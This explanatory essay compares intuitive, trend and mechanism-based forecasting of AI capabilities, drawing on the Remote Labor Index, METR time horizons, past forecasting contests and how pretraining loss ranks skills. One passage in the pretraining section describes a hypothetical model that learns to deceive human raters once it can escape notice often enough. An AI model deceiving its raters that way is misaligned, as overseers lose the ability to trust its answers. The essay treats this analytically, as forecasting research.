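# Forecasting near-term AI capabilities from how models are trained, compared with intuition and trend extrapolation

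## Three ways to forecast what AI will be able to do

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating which tasks AI systems will be able to do, how well, and by when. Companies use these estimates to decide what to automate, and regulators use them to decide what to test for. Forecasters mostly work in one of three ways. In an intuitive forecast, they start with today's systems and add whatever improvement feels reasonable. In a trend forecast, they measure a past rate of progress and extend it. In a mechanism forecast, often called first-principles reasoning, they start from how developers train models: what the training data contain, what lowers the error that training is designed to reduce, and what someone can check and reward.

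### One question, answered three ways

The Remote Labor Index is a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled from real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional labour. Human evaluators compare each AI product with the one a paid professional made. In one project, a client wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a business called Skyline Tree Services. The brief asked for a flat, two-dimensional film, set to a voiceover the client supplied, that would walk viewers through the tree-care process and build trust in the brand. A forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system given the brief and the recording will produce an advertisement that evaluators judge at least as good as the professional's.

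An intuitive forecaster would probably begin by watching the attempts from mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that newer models made smoother animations that kept better time with the audio. But a client would not have accepted the version from Fable 5, the strongest model in that round, as finished work. After watching the same clips, one viewer concludes that the models are nearly good enough and says 75%, while another feels that winning a customer's trust takes taste, which models are far from having, and says 20%. Neither can show where the other's reasoning went wrong.

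A trend forecaster would start with past scores on the index. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and in November its developer, Anthropic, reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Multiplying the percentage by the same factor again would give an impossible pass rate of nearly 700%, so it makes more sense to extend the odds, meaning passes per failure. The odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.7, a 27-fold increase in thirteen months. Another 27-fold increase over the next thirteen months would bring them to about 19, which is a pass rate of 95% in December 2027.

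That figure is rough because it is based on two endpoints, and the testers improved the software and raised the budgets between them, so part of the rise does not come from the models. It is also an average over 240 projects, so the advertisement could be among the easy ones, which Fable 5.2 may already pass, or among the last few that models will pass.

A mechanism forecaster would consider each part of the job separately. Flat animation consists of shapes, positions and timings, all of which a model can write as code, and there is plenty of public code like this. A program can run the result and compare its timing with the recording. Checking whether a homeowner would trust the company is much harder. The forecaster would therefore expect models to draw and synchronise the animation well before they can make it persuasive. They would also expect models to produce the whole advertisement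 before they can, say, playtest a real-time game, which depends on quick perception and reaction that written text hardly records. This reasoning gives an order for the tasks, but not a date such as 2027 for any of them.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

In 2023, after the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 had surprised many people, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied two existing forecasting terms to the first two of these approaches. A "zeroth-order" forecast starts from the current state of the art and adds improvements that feel reasonable. A "first-order" forecast measures the historical rate of progress and extends it, while also considering reasons why progress might slow down or speed up. Steinhardt favored the first-order method, arguing that our sense of what is reasonable is prone to bias and will produce forecasts that are too low in a fast-moving field.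 He used the method to sketch the language models of 2030.

The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" come from calculus. If a quantity is f(t) today and is changing at a rate of f′(t), the zeroth-order approximation of its level a time h from now is f(t), and the first-order approximation is f(t) + h·f′(t). Applying the first-order rule to the logarithm of a quantity means predicting exponential growth.

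The term "zeroth-order forecast" also has an older, stricter sense. In the course notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, from 2022, it means assuming that today will look like yesterday, or averaging the last few similar cases. A student who expects the homework to take seven hours, when the last three assignments took between 12 and 16, should forecast about 14. Unlike a guess that starts from GPT-4 and adds an improvement that feels reasonable, this is a measurement of sorts, and a sound one where little changes. Steinhardt conceded that even a zeroth-order forecast helps a good deal if the forecaster knows the state of the art, since many of the people astonished by ChatGPT had never tried the similar model that OpenAI had released earlier in a less convenient form.

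The course notes also show that a forecast depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. In late February 2020, extending the trend in Covid cases pointed to a crisis, while extending the trend in free intensive-care beds gave little sign of one. Trends also end. Early cases doubled roughly every 4.5 days, and had that pace continued, everyone on Earth would have been infected within four months.

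Neither "zeroth-order" nor "first-order" covers reasoning about why the trend line moves. Erdil (2025), a former researcher at the institute Epoch AI, divides forecasting methods differently in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He separates extrapolation from past and present capabilities from reasoning based on the resources the human brain uses, the training data available in each field, and the cost of giving a model feedback on whether it has done a task well. Understanding why the last two matter requires knowing how models are trained.

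### How developers make a model

Training a current language model begins with pretraining, in which developers cut a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from those before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training loss measures how good these predictions are, usually as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one given 1 has a loss of 0. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss. The AI policy researcher Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes this as imitation learning because it pushes the model towards recreating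 patterns in text written largely by humans.

The loss is an average over the whole corpus, so researchers can't tell directly from a fall in loss which tasks have become possible. They have to establish that connection separately. For instance, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a small neural network that forecasts a language model's accuracy on particular tasks from the model's losses on individual tokens and its accuracies so far.

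The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen to show the behaviour they want, such as answering a question helpfully instead of continuing the text. Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for the stage that follows. According to Toner, the Chinese company DeepSeek got the best results for its R1 model by first having it imitate thousands of long worked solutions.

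The next stage is reinforcement learning, or RL. The model receives a problem and generates a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. If the answer is right, the algorithm adjusts the model so that similar reasoning becomes more likely, and if it is wrong, less likely. Over many attempts, the model increasingly does whatever tends to earn a good score. Scoring depends on verifiability, which is how quickly, cheaply and reliably a person or program can check an answer. Programs can test code and check many mathematical answers, so in those fields the length of training depends mainly on computing power rather than human graders' time.

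People use the finished model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, keeps its notes and lets it work in many steps. For the Remote Labor Index, for example, the Center for AI Safety puts each model in a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications and allows it up to 24 hours per project. It caps spending at $50 by default, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent plays a demanding client and sends work back for revision, which the testers found improves the results. What AI will be able to do by some date therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together, and if a forecaster doesn't specify the last two, people can disagree about whether the forecast came true.

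### Benchmarks, saturation and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and its score describes performance on those tasks under the test conditions. For example, the main score of the Remote Labor Index is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's product at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks and expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on them rise. But the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not imply that AI could fully take over a digital profession. When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the institute's standard for employees.

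Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. This is a serious problem for forecasters who extrapolate trends. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can project benchmark scores years ahead, because tests hard enough to challenge future AI systems do not exist yet.

The time horizon is an attempt to get round the problem by measuring very different models on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as the human time t grows. One way to write the curve is

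P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls. At t = T the chance is exactly one half, and T is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but varies widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising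 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A suite of tasks for measuring horizons can have too few hard items, as a benchmark can. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite gave unreliable figures above 16 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing press reports, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the newest horizons at about one working week and says the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

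### What each method can deliver

Trend extrapolation mostly predicts when AI will reach a given threshold. The date follows by arithmetic from the current level and the rate of improvement, so anyone can check the calculation. Extrapolation is much less useful for predicting which task comes next, because a rising average does not show which projects make up the rise, and the time horizon ranks tasks only by how long they take people. That ranking fails on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that AI success does not fall as human time rises. Current models can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Extrapolation also doesn't work when every model so far has scored zero, because there is no rate of improvement to project forward. Erdil accordingly considers extrapolation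 often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and first-principles reasoning much better for tasks it cannot yet do.

A mechanism forecast mostly predicts the order in which AI will learn to do tasks. If one task has more training data than another and is also easier to check, AI should learn to do it first, whether progress turns out fast or slow, because the unknown speed affects both tasks. The order is unclear when one task has more data but the other is easier to check.

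Getting a date from mechanism reasoning also requires an assumption about speed. In Erdil's own attempt, finding learning algorithms as good as the brain's is assumed to take somewhere between the computation developers have already spent, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper bound on what evolution could have used. Erdil treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of roughly 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation. The 2030 date depends entirely on the estimated growth rate of computation.

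A forecaster can use intuition to predict both the order in which AI will gain abilities and when, for any task. This is useful when there is no data series and little public information about training. But the grounds for the forecast stay hidden, so a forecaster who is wrong learns only that the intuition was off, whereas one who extrapolated a trend can see whether the rate changed or the threshold was wrong.

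In practice forecasters mix the methods. Steinhardt's first-order forecast already does, because reasons to expect a slowdown or speed-up have to come from something other than the trend line. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times for the time horizon (about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025) and also argues from training that a large increase in RL might bring very fast progress on easily checked programming tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* starts from a measured tenfold rise per year and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly as it did from a small base.

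A forecaster could do the same for the tree-care advertisement, starting from the 95% that the extended line gives for the average project and then using the mechanism to assess whether a flat animation with a supplied voiceover is easier or harder than average. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

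## What goes wrong when a forecast extends a feeling about difficulty

An intuitive forecast rests on a feeling about how hard a task is. People rarely write such feelings down before the outcome is known, but forecasting contests require them to. In two contests from 2021 and 2022, participants gave numerical forecasts of AI performance on tests that looked very hard at the time. Most were too pessimistic about mathematics and language, some by a wide margin, and too optimistic about a few other things.

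### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where experienced forecasters compete for prize money. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of high-school mathematics competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, up to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what happens in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how accurately an image classifier labels pictures subtly altered to fool it.

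Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each score, so the organisers could check both the central estimate and the 90% credible interval, the range the forecasters believed had a 90% chance of containing the answer.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
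| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more of the four forecasts would miss only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU are not independent, because both measure language models, and anyone who underrated language models would probably miss on both.

Progress on the MATH benchmark was the larger surprise. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90% on the problems, while the best model had scored about 7%. The crowd thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. It expected 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was wildly optimistic. Google's Minerva model then reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the crowd's forecast.

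Minerva's result came out on the last day that counted. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly due to luck, but a later deadline would not have made the crowd accurate. Its original forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

Low effort and restrictive software don't seem to fully explain the forecasters' mistake. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 with software that had no such limit. Minerva's score fell at about the 75th percentile of their distribution, so they had given roughly a one-in-four chance that scores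 in 2026 would be higher than Minerva's in 2022. The mistake was also widespread among the paid crowd. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a forecaster reports missing badly on two of the 2022 questions and still finishing 70th out of 146.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt's group spent a one-hour meeting forecasting benchmark scores for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explained the group's reasoning and gave median forecasts of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%, well inside both forecast distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

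Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Their July median of 72.5% was hard to defend even then. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, with 54.9% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those 19. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would have added (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%, which is higher than the crowd's forecast for a year ahead.

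A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cites this experiment as showing that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records, still underestimated progress. That reading is generous to the researchers, because nobody measured the same people twice. Steinhardt's first-year "forecasts" from researchers were remarks in hallway conversations, while the second-year ones were formal predictions from people who chose to register them, with a little money at stake. Steinhardt suspects that effort and self-selection explain much of the difference, so part of the improvement may have come from asking people for a number.

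### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second contest was larger and covered more than AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to predict and debate threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Of the 172 questions in this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI achievements, including scores on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

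| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had more warning than the Hypermind crowd of 2021. At least one participant cited the first Hypermind results in the discussion as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Yet in the opening round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. According to Steinhardt, this was because they hadn't taken Minerva into account, possibly for lack of time. They later raised the forecast, but not by enough.

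The experts' lead deserves some caution because the four outcomes all depend on the same wave of language models, which makes them closer to one success than to four. The number of AI specialists was also small. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one of the tournament's questions about general AI received answers from only five of them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither specialists nor generalists had materially changed the other group's views on the threats in question.

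Some of the pessimism came from low estimates of spending rather than from views about the difficulty of mathematics. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who judges a task's difficulty correctly but underestimates the money going into it will still predict too late a date.

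### Why the forecasts came out too low

One likely cause is anchoring, which means starting from a visible number and adjusting too little. The MATH score was 6.9%, so a forecast of 12.7% nearly doubled it and probably felt bold. Hypermind displayed the current score next to each question, and someone who took part in both contests suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants.

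The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers when AI would reach various milestones. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought this was still years away, but ChatGPT arrived a few months later. The 2022 forecast was less accurate even though the respondents had six more years of evidence. Perhaps looking closely at the clumsy systems of the time made the goal seem further off, although the survey results aren't enough to confirm this.

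A score of 7% was a poor anchor for two further reasons. First, few models had attempted MATH, so the score was weak evidence of what other methods could do. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best result had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Second, a competition problem takes many steps, and each has to be right. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model can't recover from an error. If it gets each step right 77% of the time, it solves 0.77^10 of the problems, or about 7%. At 93% per step, it solves 0.93^10, or about 48%. Real problems are messier than this, but this example shows how a moderate improvement in each step can produce a large jump in the final score.

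Forecasters also seem to have assumed that machines would be slow to learn whatever people find hard. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But in the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so humans do these things without noticing the effort, while abstract reasoning is much more recent and takes conscious effort.

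The 2016 AI Impacts survey fits this fairly well. Planned Obsolescence notes that progress in robotics and game-playing was slower than the experts had expected, and progress in language, including programming, was faster. Assuming the reverse, that what people find easy will be hard for models and vice versa, doesn't produce a good forecast either. Following an ordinary conversation is effortless for a child, and language models learned to do it well before robots could reliably fold laundry. A forecaster can learn little about what a model gets to practise on from how easy or hard a task feels to a human.

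Forecasters can also make their intervals too narrow. Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median for MATH in 2024, 80.7% and 80%, but their 95th percentiles were 97.5% and 95%. A result should exceed a well-calibrated 95th percentile 5% of the time. A year later, with more information, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of exceeding Steinhardt's at 7%, the experts' at about 15%, and the superforecasters' at about 25%. Steinhardt attributes the wider interval to practice at calibration rather than better knowledge of AI, since beginners tend to underestimate how wide intervals need to be.

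People may also overrate the difficulty of their own work, because they know all the ways it can go wrong but see only the finished products of other people's work. The evidence for this is weak and anecdotal, since neither contest sorted forecasters by occupation. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had spent decades thinking about how minds work, expected it to take hundreds of years to create anything like a human mind, and by 2023 he described being caught completely off guard. After the first Hypermind results, one reader admitted to hoping, for selfish reasons, that the mathematics profession would last at least another decade. Hopes like that probably affect forecasts.

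### Errors in the other direction

Intuition is sometimes too high as well as too low, so forecasters can't fix it by adding a constant correction. The Hypermind crowd overestimated performance on adversarial CIFAR-10 by nearly four points. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were 90% sure that AI would soon beat humans at the video game Angry Birds, but Asterisk reports that it had not done so by their deadline. This sort of miss is what one would expect from Moravec's paradox, because players have to judge how a pile of blocks will fall, which people can do at a glance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which forecasters overestimated performance on a programming benchmark, with a median forecast of 88% against an actual 81%.

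Bolder claims are often too vague to score. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but adds that the prediction is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven.

The XPT participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from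 specialists' ordinary enthusiasm for their own field, at a time when AI happened to progress quickly.

### How much of the error was intuition?

Few of these people worked from feeling alone. Professional forecasters of the kind Hypermind recruits also use base rates, comparisons with similar cases and trend extrapolation, so neither contest isolates intuition. The contests show only that experienced people's overall forecasts for language and mathematics were too low in 2021 and 2022.

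Trend extrapolation had very little data to use for MATH. There was no series of scores over time, only a comparison across models of different sizes. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that without better algorithms this trend would not lead to substantial progress. A forecaster who looked for data therefore found some that agreed with the feeling that the problems were hard, so we can't tell afterwards whether the feeling or the data caused the error.

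The XPT allows a rough comparison, because the Forecasting Research Institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule, so whatever judgement they added to the trend did not help on average. But this result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that judgement made the AI forecasts worse. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and mechanical rules do well on those.

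Judgement improved at least one AI forecast. The score on the MATH benchmark had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, about 2.9 points a month. Steinhardt calculated that another year at that rate would give 85.1%, but found that progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden jump, and so guessed that MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. That gave a forecast of 71%, and the actual score was 69.6%. Although the 60% was a guess, it was a rate that Steinhardt could compare with those of other benchmarks, which isn't possible with a feeling that competition mathematics is "really hard".

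### A test for intuition in disguise

People who know how developers train models can still make these errors, because a feeling about difficulty is easy to restate in technical language. For example, someone might argue that AI will not soon produce a persuasive version of the tree-care company's animated advertisement, because models learn by imitating text and persuasion requires an understanding of people. The speaker has given no measure of how persuasive current advertisements are or how much imitation can improve them, even though the argument sounds like a mechanism forecast. If a model made a persuasive advertisement next month, the speaker could say that it had merely copied a good example.

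To make a real mechanism argument, a forecaster names a process that happens when developers train a model or people run it. The forecaster also states how much that process contributes, or how much of some input it needs, and what result would make them give the argument up.

A forecaster can rebuild the advertisement argument to meet this standard by naming a process and a quantity to measure. Developers can train a model to persuade only if they can score its attempts, which means collecting reactions from viewers, and that is slow and expensive. The forecaster could show viewers pairs of advertisements, one by the AI and one by a professional, and measure how often they trust the company more after seeing the AI's version. If that share passed one half while developers were still collecting very few viewer reactions, the argument would be wrong. The same standard applies to optimists,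 who might say that AI will master advertising soon because companies are "training on it", without saying what they are training on or how much it has helped so far.

Steinhardt's forecast for MATH is an example of such an argument. Minerva attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. For a smaller version of the model, this majority vote was right on about 43% of the problems, but at least 68% had a correct solution among 256 attempts. A better way of choosing between attempts could therefore raise the score by up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 points easy to imagine. If researchers had built better selection methods and scores had not risen, that part of the forecast would have failed.

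Researchers found a better selection method that added about 10 points, but the contest rules excluded it because of its training data. Without it, the eligible score was 69.6%. Steinhardt later estimated that about 8 points came from further training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions, and most of the rest from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva. The original list had left out the additional data that new models train on. It had also left out the possibility that a new model could be worse in some respect. GPT-4, for example, had seen far less specialised mathematics than Minerva.

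The quantity is the easiest part of the test to fake. *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* points out that formal forecasts also contain made-up numbers, which are just harder to argue with when the result is several mathematical steps away. Steinhardt's list includes both measurement-based and intuitive estimates. The estimate that better training would add 4 points was based on measurements showing that making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, and that better training was worth about as much as a model 4 times larger. Steinhardt called the estimate of 5 points for training on more mathematical text "intuitive". A forecaster who labels each number as measured, calculated or guessed lets the reader see how much of the total depends on guesses.

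An argument can pass this test and still mislead. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" named a process (making models larger) and a quantity (the slow rise in accuracy with size), and a large gain from size alone would have refuted its argument. The argument was arguably right. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger added only 7 points, while majority voting alone added almost 17. But anyone who took the argument to mean that progress on MATH would be slow was badly wrong, because better methods arrived within a year and a half.

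## What pretraining teaches first

A forecaster making a mechanism argument about pretraining has to say how, and how much, an ability would help a model predict text. The more an ability helps, the earlier the model should learn it, and the model may never learn abilities that help very little. Researchers have tested this idea on small artificial networks and on language models both during and after training. It ranks simple skills fairly well, but a forecaster who looks only at how common a skill is will often get the order wrong.

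### Steinhardt's two rules

Steinhardt's *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) proposes two rules for predicting abilities that current models lack. The first is that an ability that would lower the training loss will probably appear in later models, even if there is little sign of it today. Larger models trained on more data reliably reach a lower loss, and they have to learn something new to do so. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models grow and their training data improve. A heuristic here is any procedure a model uses to arrive at its output.

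The first rule explains in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. Web pages are full of lists, tables and glossaries, and a model that detects that a page pairs English words with French ones can predict the next entry far better than a model that doesn't. The rule also explains why models learn arithmetic, because receipts, exercises and accounts contain totals that a model can predict only by adding or by having seen the same sum before.

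The pretraining loss is less useful for forecasting chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. During pretraining, a model only continues other people's text and can't add any working of its own. A habit of writing out its own steps therefore doesn't lower the loss, although learning to continue other people's worked solutions does. When researchers first asked models to reason in steps, small models did worse than when they answered directly, and only very large ones did better.

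Suppose a model gets 30% of a certain kind of question right by answering directly, and that it could instead write out a solution in five steps, all of which have to be right. At 70% accuracy per step, the written solution succeeds about 17% of the time, so answering directly is better. At 90% per step, the written solution succeeds 59% of the time. A complex procedure can therefore look useless until shortly before it becomes the best one available.

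Steinhardt gives a more worrying example, in which human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that the rater doesn't notice gets 6.5, and one that the rater catches gets 1. If p is the chance of escaping notice, deception scores better on average when 6.5p + (1 − p) > 6, or when p is above about 0.91. A model that could fool the raters 85% of the time would still score higher by being honest, so testers might see no deception from a model close to that threshold. In practice p would vary between questions, and deception would probably appear first where raters are easiest to fool.

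Most of the abilities that Steinhardt used to support the rules were already known in 2023, and explaining an ability afterwards is easier than predicting it. The first rule, as stated, also excludes almost nothing, because knowledge of nearly any subject people write about, including chess, tax law and knitting patterns, would help a model predict text to some degree. The rule is useful for ranking abilities only when the forecaster estimates how much each one would improve the model's predictions of text.

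### How much loss a skill saves

Researchers often measure loss in nats, the unit that results from using the natural logarithm in −ln p. Lowering the loss on a token by one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by e, about 2.72. Lowering it by 2 nats multiplies the probability by about 7.4, for instance from 0.10 to 0.74. Lowering it by 0.1 nats multiplies the probability by only about 1.1, for instance from 0.50 to 0.55.

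Suppose that a model needs to balance chemical equations to predict one token in 100,000, and that having this skill lowers its loss on that token by 2 nats. Its average loss then falls by 2 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00002 nats. Now suppose that a punctuation pattern affects one token in 100, and that learning it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 0.1 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.001 nats, which is fifty times as much. On this basis the model should learn the punctuation pattern first, even though chemists would find the other skill more useful.

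A skill that helps in several kinds of text lowers the average loss per token by the total of f × s across them, where f is the share of all tokens affected and s is the number of nats saved on each. This total is relatively large for addition because it helps a little in many kinds of text. The reduction also depends on what the model already knows. A model can complete "2 + 2 =" from memory, so learning to add lowers loss only on sums it hasn't memorised.

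Learning a skill can reduce the average loss by far too little for anyone to notice. If that loss is around 2 nats, the chemistry skill lowers it by one part in 100,000, and a developer would not see the drop on a loss graph. Forecasters can rarely measure f or s. A rough count in a public collection of web text may show which of two skills a model will learn first if one reduces the loss thousands of times as much as the other, but not if the reductions are within a factor of ten.

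### Does training find the skill?

Some alignment researchers object to this whole style of argument. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting the parameters, only takes small steps from where the model is now. Someone who describes an ability in English and points out that it would lower the loss has compared a finished model that has the ability with one that doesn't. They haven't shown that a series of small steps, each lowering the loss, leads from one to the other.

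The critics also point out that training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Developers stop early because further training would be a poor use of computing power. A small model can also reach a much lower loss when it is trained to copy a larger model's probabilities, a technique called distillation, than when it is trained on the data directly, so ordinary training must miss improvements that the small model could make.

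Defenders reply that training does favour low loss, but together with the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some kinds of solution more easily than others. Nobody knows exactly how the two trade off, so defenders suggest assuming that future models will reach a certain loss, then asking which way of reaching it would be easiest to learn. The critics reject this too, because they know of no theory precise enough to justify it.

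The objection holds against the first rule as a proof, but Steinhardt didn't treat it as one. He conceded that the loss might level off, that other abilities might account for its fall, and that some networks cannot carry out some computations. Ranking skills by how much they reduce the loss is a weaker claim, and researchers can test it by training models and recording which skills they learn first.

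### Rare and complex skills need larger models

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out the order exactly for a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of separate features. A feature's "utility" is π × λ, where π is the task's share of the training data and λ is how much the feature reduces the loss on that task. This is the same product as f × s. They proved that a network with room for N features gets the lowest loss by keeping the N with the highest utility.

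Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. In each task, the first feature reduces loss by 1 unit, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for only four features minimizes its loss by learning four features of the common task and nothing about the rare one, and more data won't change that. A network with room for five can also learn the rare task's first feature.

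The theorem also lets us define a complex task as one whose savings are spread over many features that each save a little. In a simple task, a few features account for most of the savings. If two tasks are equally common and have the same total saving, a network of limited size will learn more of the simple one.

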